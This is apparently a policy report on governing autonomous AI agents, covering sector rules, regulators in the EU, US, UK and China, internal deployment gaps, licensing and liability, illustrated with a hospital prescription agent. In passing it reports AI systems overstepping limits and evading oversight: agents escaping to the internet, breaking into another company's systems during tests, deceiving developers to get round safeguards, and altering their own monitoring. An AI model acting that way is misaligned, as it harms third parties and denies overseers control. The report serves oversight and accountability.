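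Consumer credit law is stricter about explanations. A US lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and official commentary on the rule says those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a points-based score can do this easily. If an applicant lost 40 points for a short credit history and 15 for high balances, the lender knows which reason to list first. A lender that uses a language model has no such breakdown to rely on.

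Konrad and colleagues note that the US consumer finance regulator said in a 2022 document, since withdrawn, that this duty applied equally to black-box models. The duty itself remains, and it may discourage opaque models in lending more than any explicit interpretability rule does in the other four sectors.

### Defence: human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can include deciding when and where to activate the weapon. It does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often assume it does.

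Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. Developers have to show through realistic testing that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapon should keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or ask for instructions. The staff involved must understand the technology well enough for their roles. Its data sources and design must be auditable, but nobody has to inspect a neural network's activations.

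Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A bigger weakness is that the same department commissions, approves and uses the weapons. It has plenty of expertise, but a hospital that approved its own agent would have no independent check.

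In early 2026, the department and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the use of Anthropic's models. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings, in March and April, reached different outcomes.

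Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and offered to help with research to make the technology more reliable. On surveillance, it argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet address this.

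The department objected to a private supplier deciding which military operations were acceptable. It argued that elected officials and the law set those limits, and that commanders could not depend on a company's permission in a crisis. It also said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement.

Each side had a reasonable point. The deployer is responsible for how it uses a system, and it would be strange for a software company to overrule a government on military policy. But the developer knows more about how its model fails, and a lawful use can still be unsafe. Directive 3000.09 is supposed to settle questions of reliability through testing, so Anthropic's warning should have counted as evidence in that process. The warning would have been more useful if it had included failure rates for specific military tasks.

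### Checking one scorecard for the sectors

Konrad and colleagues rate how well existing rules cover the six components of Verification Coverage. "High" means law, binding agency process or routine practice provides the component. "Medium" means the component is partial, voluntary or unevenly enforced, and "low" means it is thin or hard to use in practice.

| Sector | Defined use | Verification | Monitoring | Accountability | Appeals | Withdrawal |
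|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

The ratings are presented as an illustration, not a measurement or a legal judgment. The table has no row for aviation or defence, and several entries look doubtful when compared with the rules.

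Medicine's "high" rating for verification relies partly on the FDA's criterion that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. But that criterion helps decide which software is not regulated as a device, so authorised devices don't have to meet it. Utah's programme also falls outside the strong authorisation process that the row describes.

The monitoring column seems inconsistent in rating autonomous systems "high" and medicine "low". Both probably deserve "medium". Autonomous systems score "high" largely because companies must report certain crashes, but those reports alone don't give a crash rate, which also depends on how far the cars have driven. Medicine scores "low" because few device documents include a planned study after release, but device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries.

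Credit should be rated "medium" for monitoring rather than "low", because supervisors have expected banks to monitor their models since 2011, although the public rarely sees the results. Its "high" rating for appeals is generous, because the right to know why a lender refused an application does not include a right to have the decision reconsidered.

Even so, every row of the table has at least one "low", including those for the sectors that have been regulated longest. Complying with a sector's rules therefore does not satisfy all six conditions, and the deployer has to fill the gaps.

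### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Most of these rules were designed for products with a narrow function. A runway detector receives camera images and reports where the runway is. Its developers can specify the light and visibility it needs, and it can't do anything else even if it fails. The prescription agent also has one job, but the model behind it can write software, search for passwords and persuade people. A patient's message can contain anything, so there is no simple range of acceptable inputs to monitor.

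The hospital can narrow the agent's function by restricting its tools and sending unusual requests to a pharmacist. But evidence that the agent renews prescriptions well doesn't cover what the model could do if those restrictions failed. Approval of a runway detector can rest mostly on its performance, but for a general-purpose agent the hospital has to test the restrictions as thoroughly as the model itself.

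Stable versions are also harder to guarantee. To copy EASA's ban on learning during operation, a hospital would have to control the agent's memory as well as keep the model it approved. If the agent saves notes about past cases and reads them later, its behaviour can change even though its weights haven't. The hospital could clear the memory after each request, or let the agent use only notes that staff have approved.

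A pre-approved change plan could still work for small updates, such as adding a thirteenth drug to the permitted list. For a new model, the hospital and its regulator could agree on the tests in advance, but they could not specify how the model will differ from the old one. The new model should therefore start again with a low volume limit, even if it passes every saved test.

Of these conditions, knowing the types of failure in advance is the hardest to apply to autonomous AI. Doctors know roughly how a stroke detector fails, because it either misses a stroke or reports one that isn't there. But few people planning a security test in early 2026 would have listed "the model breaks into another company's database" among the likely failures.

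Aviation's assurance levels offer a partial solution because they are based on the consequences of a failure rather than its cause. The hospital can identify the worst action the agent could take through each of its connections, without having to predict why the agent might take it. If the agent can only send renewals at the existing dose, the worst case is a large number of inappropriate renewals, which a volume limit and a four-hour hold can contain. If it can also edit patients' allergy records, one bad edit could lead another doctor to prescribe a fatal drug months later. EASA's approach would be to keep AI from editing allergy records until there was much more experience with using it for renewals.

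## Public authorities that could enforce the conditions

A hospital can adopt every condition described so far and then drop one when it becomes inconvenient, unless somebody can make it comply. To enforce the conditions, an authority must be able to demand evidence, inspect the company concerned, and block or withdraw a system. It also needs staff who understand what they find. No authority in the table clearly meets all four requirements, at least for the risks that autonomous systems pose.

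| Authority | Can it demand evidence? | Can it see inside the company? | Can it block or withdraw a system? | Has it the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, if it opens an evaluation | Yes | About 125 in 2025, for enforcement and much else |
| EU national authorities, for high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Yes, including source code in some cases | Yes | Varies by country |
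| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | No | Only what developers agree to show | No, although its parent department has used export controls | Borrows experts from other agencies |
| California and New York | Yes, mostly summaries | No | No | Neither law relies on state testers |
| Illinois | Yes, including a full audit report from 2028 | Through a private auditor | No | Relies on the auditor |
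| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No | By agreement | No | Yes, for technical tests |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Partly | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, but it concentrates on content |

### Europe's broad powers and late deadlines

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, which would include the hospital's prescription agent if it needed a third-party assessment as a medical product.

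Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents, require access to its model, including the source code, and test the model or have outside experts test it. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

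Many large developers use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, within the Act's limits. Signatories must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they also judge whether a change is material.

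The main check on a high-risk system before sale is a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. For medical devices and other products that need a third-party assessment, it is done by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved and the manufacturer pays. A notified body would therefore assess the prescription agent if it were such a device, while the maker of an agent that screens job applicants could approve its own product.

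These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law adopted in 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most of the duties do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date until someone significantly changes its design. A hospital could install an agent in July 2028 and keep using it without meeting most of these duties, although replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

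Staffing is the weakest part of the European system. The AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, including people who fund research and promote the use of AI. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that are supposed to handle the rest of the enforcement.

### How Washington blocked a model without a licensing law

The US government has no general AI law to enforce, yet in June 2026 it took two of the most capable models off the market.

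In May, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett described a system in which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). The executive order President Trump signed in June was much weaker. It set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities and called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days before release.

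By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relies on no statute that would allow it. If the order had imposed one, a developer could have sued and would probably have won quickly.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are authorized by statute. Its directive barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

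Export controls are a poor way to enforce the conditions a hospital cares about. They restrict which foreigners can obtain a technology, so officials can impose them without showing that a model is unsafe for patients, and may have no reason to act when one is. The controls on Fable also gave deployers no time to prepare. A US hospital whose prescription agent ran on Fable would have lost the agent for 19 days, during which about 7,600 renewals would have come in.

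Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Without published criteria, a developer can't know what it has to prove, and a hospital can't tell whether the government's tests covered anything relevant to its patients.

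CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. By May it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes another group, TRAINS, which includes members from several departments and the National Security Agency and tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. These tests are sensible for a national security body, but passing them would not show that a model gets medication doses right.

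Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator. CAISI's tests may still be rigorous, but it cannot compel a developer that dislikes the results to take part again.

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed the first deadlines with the president's AI task force, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire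 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord's deadline at least lets the public see which companies missed it. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, no matter how little the contract lets the auditor see. The accord is also not legally binding, so it does not prevent the company from ending the contract after the deadline.

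### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had in early December 2026 to replace this improvised system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
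|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |
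| Republican sponsor | None on the revised bill | None | Maloy |

SAFE AI would help a regulator the most, because the regulator's own staff would see the models and could check a developer's account of them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says SAFE AI would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

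The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. Anthropic released at least five major models in the ten months to November 2026, so the standards could take effect several generations after the models that prompted them. Until then, the emergency power would be hard to use well because the evaluators who would supply the evidence might not be in place.

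FRONTIER has changed a good deal since the summer. The July version would have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its reporting rules covered any loss of control, as well as cases where a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards and so made a catastrophe materially more likely (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The deception rule applied only "outside a designed evaluation". This exception is reasonable, since testers often deliberately tempt models to deceive them. But the worst known incidents of 2026 began inside security tests and then reached real companies, so the wording would need to make clear that the exception no longer applies once a test affects outsiders.

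Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Such a threshold could also miss harm spread across many hospitals, because each hospital's share could look small. An agent that seriously injures one patient a year at each of 1,000 hospitals causes 1,000 serious injuries a year, but someone has to combine the hospitals' counts to find that total.

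None of these proposals is law. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What Illinois adds to California and New York

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Developers write all of these documents themselves, and neither state requires an independent check.

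Legislators in both states considered requiring independent evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the first version of RAISE required a third-party evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers there must disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but they don't have to use one.

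Illinois kept the requirement for independent audits. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Cooley. The auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest. It determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to give the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

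This should catch a company that promises monitoring and doesn't do it, but it is less useful against a company that promises too little. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to test for dangerous behaviour once before each major release. An auditor can confirm that the test took place, but one test may not be enough, and the developer could miss a serious problem while fully complying with its framework.

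None of the three states can order a developer to withdraw a model under these laws. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. States mostly rely on fines, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in every hour.

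The laws are also written for disasters. In the US bills that CSIS compared, a catastrophe means at least 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, depending on the bill. An agent that harms two patients a week at one hospital would fall far below those thresholds, so medical regulators and the courts would have to deal with it.

### Testers in Britain and gatekeepers in China

AISI has expertise but no power to block anything, almost the reverse of the US Commerce Department in June. It is part of the British government's science and technology department, has a budget of about £66 million a year, and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Developers give it early access to their models by agreement. It can't demand that access, fine a company or stop a release.

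That makes AISI a good source of evidence for authorities that can enforce the conditions. It caught the unsanctioned actions in its July security tests within three days, faster than Anthropic or OpenAI noticed their own cases. But developers sometimes give AISI very little time, and a regulator who relies on its results should take that into account.

In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao compares China's compulsory pre-release check with the US government's new testing. Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. In practice, a service cannot launch until the process is complete.

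A technical standard for these assessments requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Most of the questions test what a model says, such as whether it undermines the state or discriminates, so officials learn little from them about what an agent might do with a hospital's records. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so China too has a regulatory gap for internal use.

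Vietnam's AI law is closer to the conditions a hospital would want. According to Cooley, it requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent tests before deployment and again after significant changes.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer often uses its most capable model internally before anyone else can, with fewer safeguards and more access than the version customers get. The model may write the company's code or start training runs. Regulators learn about public products from users, researchers and competitors, but nobody outside the company sees an internal system. Kwon and Casper examined how EU rules, California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill dealt with such systems as of January 2026, and found three gaps.

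Some rules may not cover AI that a company uses only internally. An agent might start as an experiment and gradually take over most of a company's code review without any manager deciding to deploy it, so a rule that applies at deployment may never apply. California and New York cover a model that a developer uses "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The EU's rules are broader and cover a system that a company puts into service for its "own use". Their research exemption applies only to systems built solely for scientific research, which probably excludes a model used to speed up commercial development. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban the deployment of systems that fail its requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a model used only inside it.

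Timing causes another gap in reporting. A developer might assess an internal agent in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. By March it could be a very different system, but no new report is required if the developer considers each change minor. The quarterly summaries in California and New York limit the delay, but only if the company knows what is happening. If OpenAI had filed a summary at the end of June, it would probably have left out its agents' escape to the internet in May, because the company's leaders had not yet understood it.

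A regulator can't request documents about a system it doesn't know exists, and this is the hardest gap to close. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries. In the EU, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. Before that, the office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

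Employees can fill some of this gap. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE. Even with protection, an employee has to recognise the problem and be willing to risk their career by reporting it.

In nuclear power, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. SAFE AI's embedded evaluators would be the nearest equivalent for AI. The policy group LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments.

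As a simpler first step than permanent inspectors, a regulator could require each developer to keep a register of every internal agent that can change production code, start training runs or alter its own monitoring, and to let inspectors choose which agents' logs to read. Defining the register by what agents can do avoids arguments over whether an agent counts as "research" or "deployment". The register would still impose some paperwork on harmless experiments, and a dishonest company could leave an agent off it.

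### How much a check before release is worth

A government test protects people only if the developer submits the model, the testers find the danger and somebody can act on it. If s, d and b are the chances of each step, given that the previous one succeeded, then:

chance of stopping a dangerous model = s × d × b

Suppose developers submit 90 percent of dangerous models for testing, testers detect the danger in half of those, and the authority blocks one in five of the models it knows to be dangerous. The authority then stops 9 percent of all dangerous models. If testers detected the danger in every dangerous model submitted, this would rise to 18 percent. If testers still missed half but the authority blocked every model it knew to be dangerous, it would rise to 45 percent.

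The figures are invented, but they show why it matters that AISI and CAISI cannot block a release themselves. Legislation could quickly give them that power, but improving detection through legislation is harder. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature can require an evaluation by a certain date, but the evaluation may be poor if nobody has worked out how to measure the risk.

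An authority's capacity depends partly on how many staff it has. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took two and a half staff eleven weeks, or about 27 staff-weeks, for one question at one company. Asking five questions of that size at each of six companies once a year would take around 825 staff-weeks, or about 18 people working full time. A government can afford that, but it would be harder to find 18 people who can do the work and would accept a public salary instead of a developer's. CAISI has also had leadership problems. Axios reported that a former Anthropic employee was pushed out as its director after four days.

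A check before release can't cover what a hospital later does with the model, so an authority that wants to prevent harm there needs some power over deployers as well as developers. The EU AI Act gives authorities this power for high-risk uses, while the three US state laws place their duties on developers.

### Whether any of these laws requires interpretability

None of the enacted laws described here requires a developer to show how its model computes its outputs. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Four duties appeared in all nine: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Neither Cooley's list of duties under the Illinois law nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three federal bills includes interpretability.

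The EU AI Act's wording comes closest to requiring an examination of a system's internal workings, since it requires documentation of the system's general logic and staff who can interpret its output. A provider can meet both requirements without tracing any of the system's internal computations. China's officials can ask how an algorithm works, but a description of its design and training would normally answer them.

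The 2025 federal bill would let officials obtain a model's weights, so they could try white-box methods themselves. Some of these rules could also cover interpretability later without a new statute. The Code of Practice refers to "the state of the art", which changes as methods improve, and SAFE AI would let the government set safety standards. Either could include a white-box check that has passed a readiness test like the one described earlier.

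### The argument over licensing

Under a licensing system, developers could release an advanced model only with the government's approval, which it would refuse if the model failed a test. Critics have four main objections to licensing, and each identifies a real drawback.

One drawback of government review is delay. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* favors industry standards that grow out of experience, because they can adapt more easily than a government process. Delay can also harm patients. Suppose pharmacists make a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 prescription renewals and a new AI agent makes one in 1 of every 4,000. If a review holds up the agent for 30 days and the hospital handles 12,000 renewals in that time, three more patients will receive a harmful renewal than if the agent had been in use.

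If the agent is instead a bad one that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 200 renewals, it causes 60 harmful renewals in a month, compared with six by the pharmacists. Assuming the hospital would have needed a month to notice, a review that keeps this agent out prevents 54 of them. On these figures, the review does more good than harm if it stops more than one bad agent for every 18 good ones it delays. A review takes just as long if it detects nothing, so the case for licensing depends heavily on whether the testers can tell good agents from bad ones.

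Established companies could also capture the regulator. AEI warns that licensing could become a "competitive moat" around these companies, which can afford the lawyers and may help to write the rules. High thresholds reduce this problem. The main duties in Illinois apply only above $500 million in revenue, so a new company can grow a long way before they apply to it. But thresholds don't stop large companies from shaping the standards, and a regulator that depends on those companies for access and staff may become too sympathetic to them.

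The James Madison Institute is more worried about the government, because officials who stand between a company and its revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including on what models may say. It cites China's control over AI products as a warning. The concern is more than theoretical, since the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models during the company's dispute with the US administration over military use. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but without published criteria, outsiders can't rule it out.

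This is a stronger argument against the present system than against a licensing law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's actions in June "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the ban as "chaotic". A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons, meet a deadline and defend a refusal in court. The government has already blocked a model without any of these requirements in place.

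Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions that create major uncertainty for companies. A developer, or a hospital that depends on the model, may find a predictable 30-day review easier to plan around than an order that can arrive on any day after release.

The last objection is foreign competition. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases and exports threaten to slow US companies and help Chinese competitors sell models abroad. Supporters of licensing can partly answer this by noting that China also checks services before they reach its public, though those checks focus on content and may not slow the models it exports. A licensing law could also separate two policies that the June directive combined. Barring foreigners from a model directly deprives its developer of foreign customers, while a safety review that applies to everyone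 mostly causes delay.

In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Senate leaders that voluntary agreements cover only what companies allow. In its letter (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

How much a licence helps foreign competitors also depends on whom it binds. If the law covers only American developers, a hospital that can't get an approved model could download a Chinese one with published weights and run it without review. If the law covers any model offered or used in the country, as the EU's rules largely do, foreign developers face the same test there. For downloaded weights, the regulator may have no company it can fine, so it would have to enforce the rule against the hospital.

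## Liability, insurance and purchasing rules

Even without a licensing body, courts can make whoever causes an injury pay for it, insurers can refuse to cover careless deployments, and large buyers can refuse to sign contracts until they see the evidence they want. All three already have these powers but have little experience using them on autonomous AI.

### Proving fault when nobody can explain the error

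Suppose a patient tells the hospital that they have been fainting, and the prescription agent ignores the message and renews their blood-pressure tablets. The patient faints again and breaks a hip. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

The developer can show months of testing, and the hospital can show that it followed the developer's instructions. The mistake could have come from a flaw in the model, a badly written prompt or a missing rule about patients' messages. The patient's expert would need the exact model version and all the input it received to find out which, and might still fail.

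Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a patient hurt by an agent that everyone handled carefully would get no compensation.

A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to take precautions that courts can't assess. Suppose a new training method costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million in injuries. If no court could tell that the developer should have used it, the developer saves $2 million by skipping it. If the developer has to pay for injuries whether or not it was at fault, it saves $3 million by using the method. But it might then also pay for errors the hospital could have prevented more cheaply, for example by sending every message to a pharmacist.

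### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products first sold or used after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault and counts software as a product. A company is a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand or develops a product for its own use. A hospital that builds an agent around a rented model could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, alongside the model's developer.

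The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but gets help with the evidence. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form. In some situations, the court then presumes what the patient can't prove:

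| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
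| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row suits opaque models especially well. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it has to explain the system's behaviour, which the patient could not have done. The second row will be less useful at first, because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start later.

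It is also unclear when an agent's mistake counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide whether people are entitled to expect no harmful prescription renewals from an agent, or no more than a pharmacist would make.

A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers of opaque models will probably rely on this defence, but it should get weaker as interpretability improves. The test is whether science could have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company knew, so a developer that skipped an effective white-box check would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. If the manufacturer still controls the software after the sale, scientific knowledge that emerges during that period also counts.

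### What the withdrawn directive would have added

Under the new directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data outside professional use. A patient with a broken hip can claim lost wages, but someone whose AI agent sends their savings to the wrong account can't claim for the loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

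Victims of purely financial harm or discrimination must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

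*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants any new law to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members have similar concerns about companies' experiments.

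Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive for the break-in that happened during a test, because it is a company. Even a person harmed in such a test might fail, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it had neither put the product on the market nor put it into service.

### American proposals on unintended acts

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but courts have few precedents to guide them. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the law is unsettled on how careful developers must be and how they share responsibility with users. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could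 do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Three proposals in Congress would change this, though none is law:

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy | It failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities |
| Rep. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | Its model caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
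| SAFE AI discussion draft | Its model took unintended actions against third parties |

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to show that the developer's limits were unreasonable, even though only the developer can examine the system. Trahan's draft removes that requirement. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. Some senators from both parties want to go further and make developers and users criminally liable for misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

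### The evidence a deployer needs in its contract

A hospital may be legally required to explain a decision but unable to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and people, often in different organisations. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved, its settings or any later processing.

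If a hospital's logs show only the patient's message and the wrong renewal, the hospital can't tell whether the developer updated the model, hospital staff changed the prompt, or the system retrieved another patient's record. The hospital would be responsible for the last two but perhaps not the first.

It can avoid this by asking for the missing evidence before it signs. The periods below are suggestions:

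| Contract term | What the developer agrees to |
|---|---|
| Logs | Record the details listed above for every action, give the hospital a copy, and keep them for at least ten years |
| Notice of changes | Give 90 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its built-in instructions, and keep the old version available until then |
| Audit rights | Let an expert chosen by the hospital inspect the records after a serious incident and rerun the case on the same version |
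| Help with claims | Supply evidence within ten days of a request |

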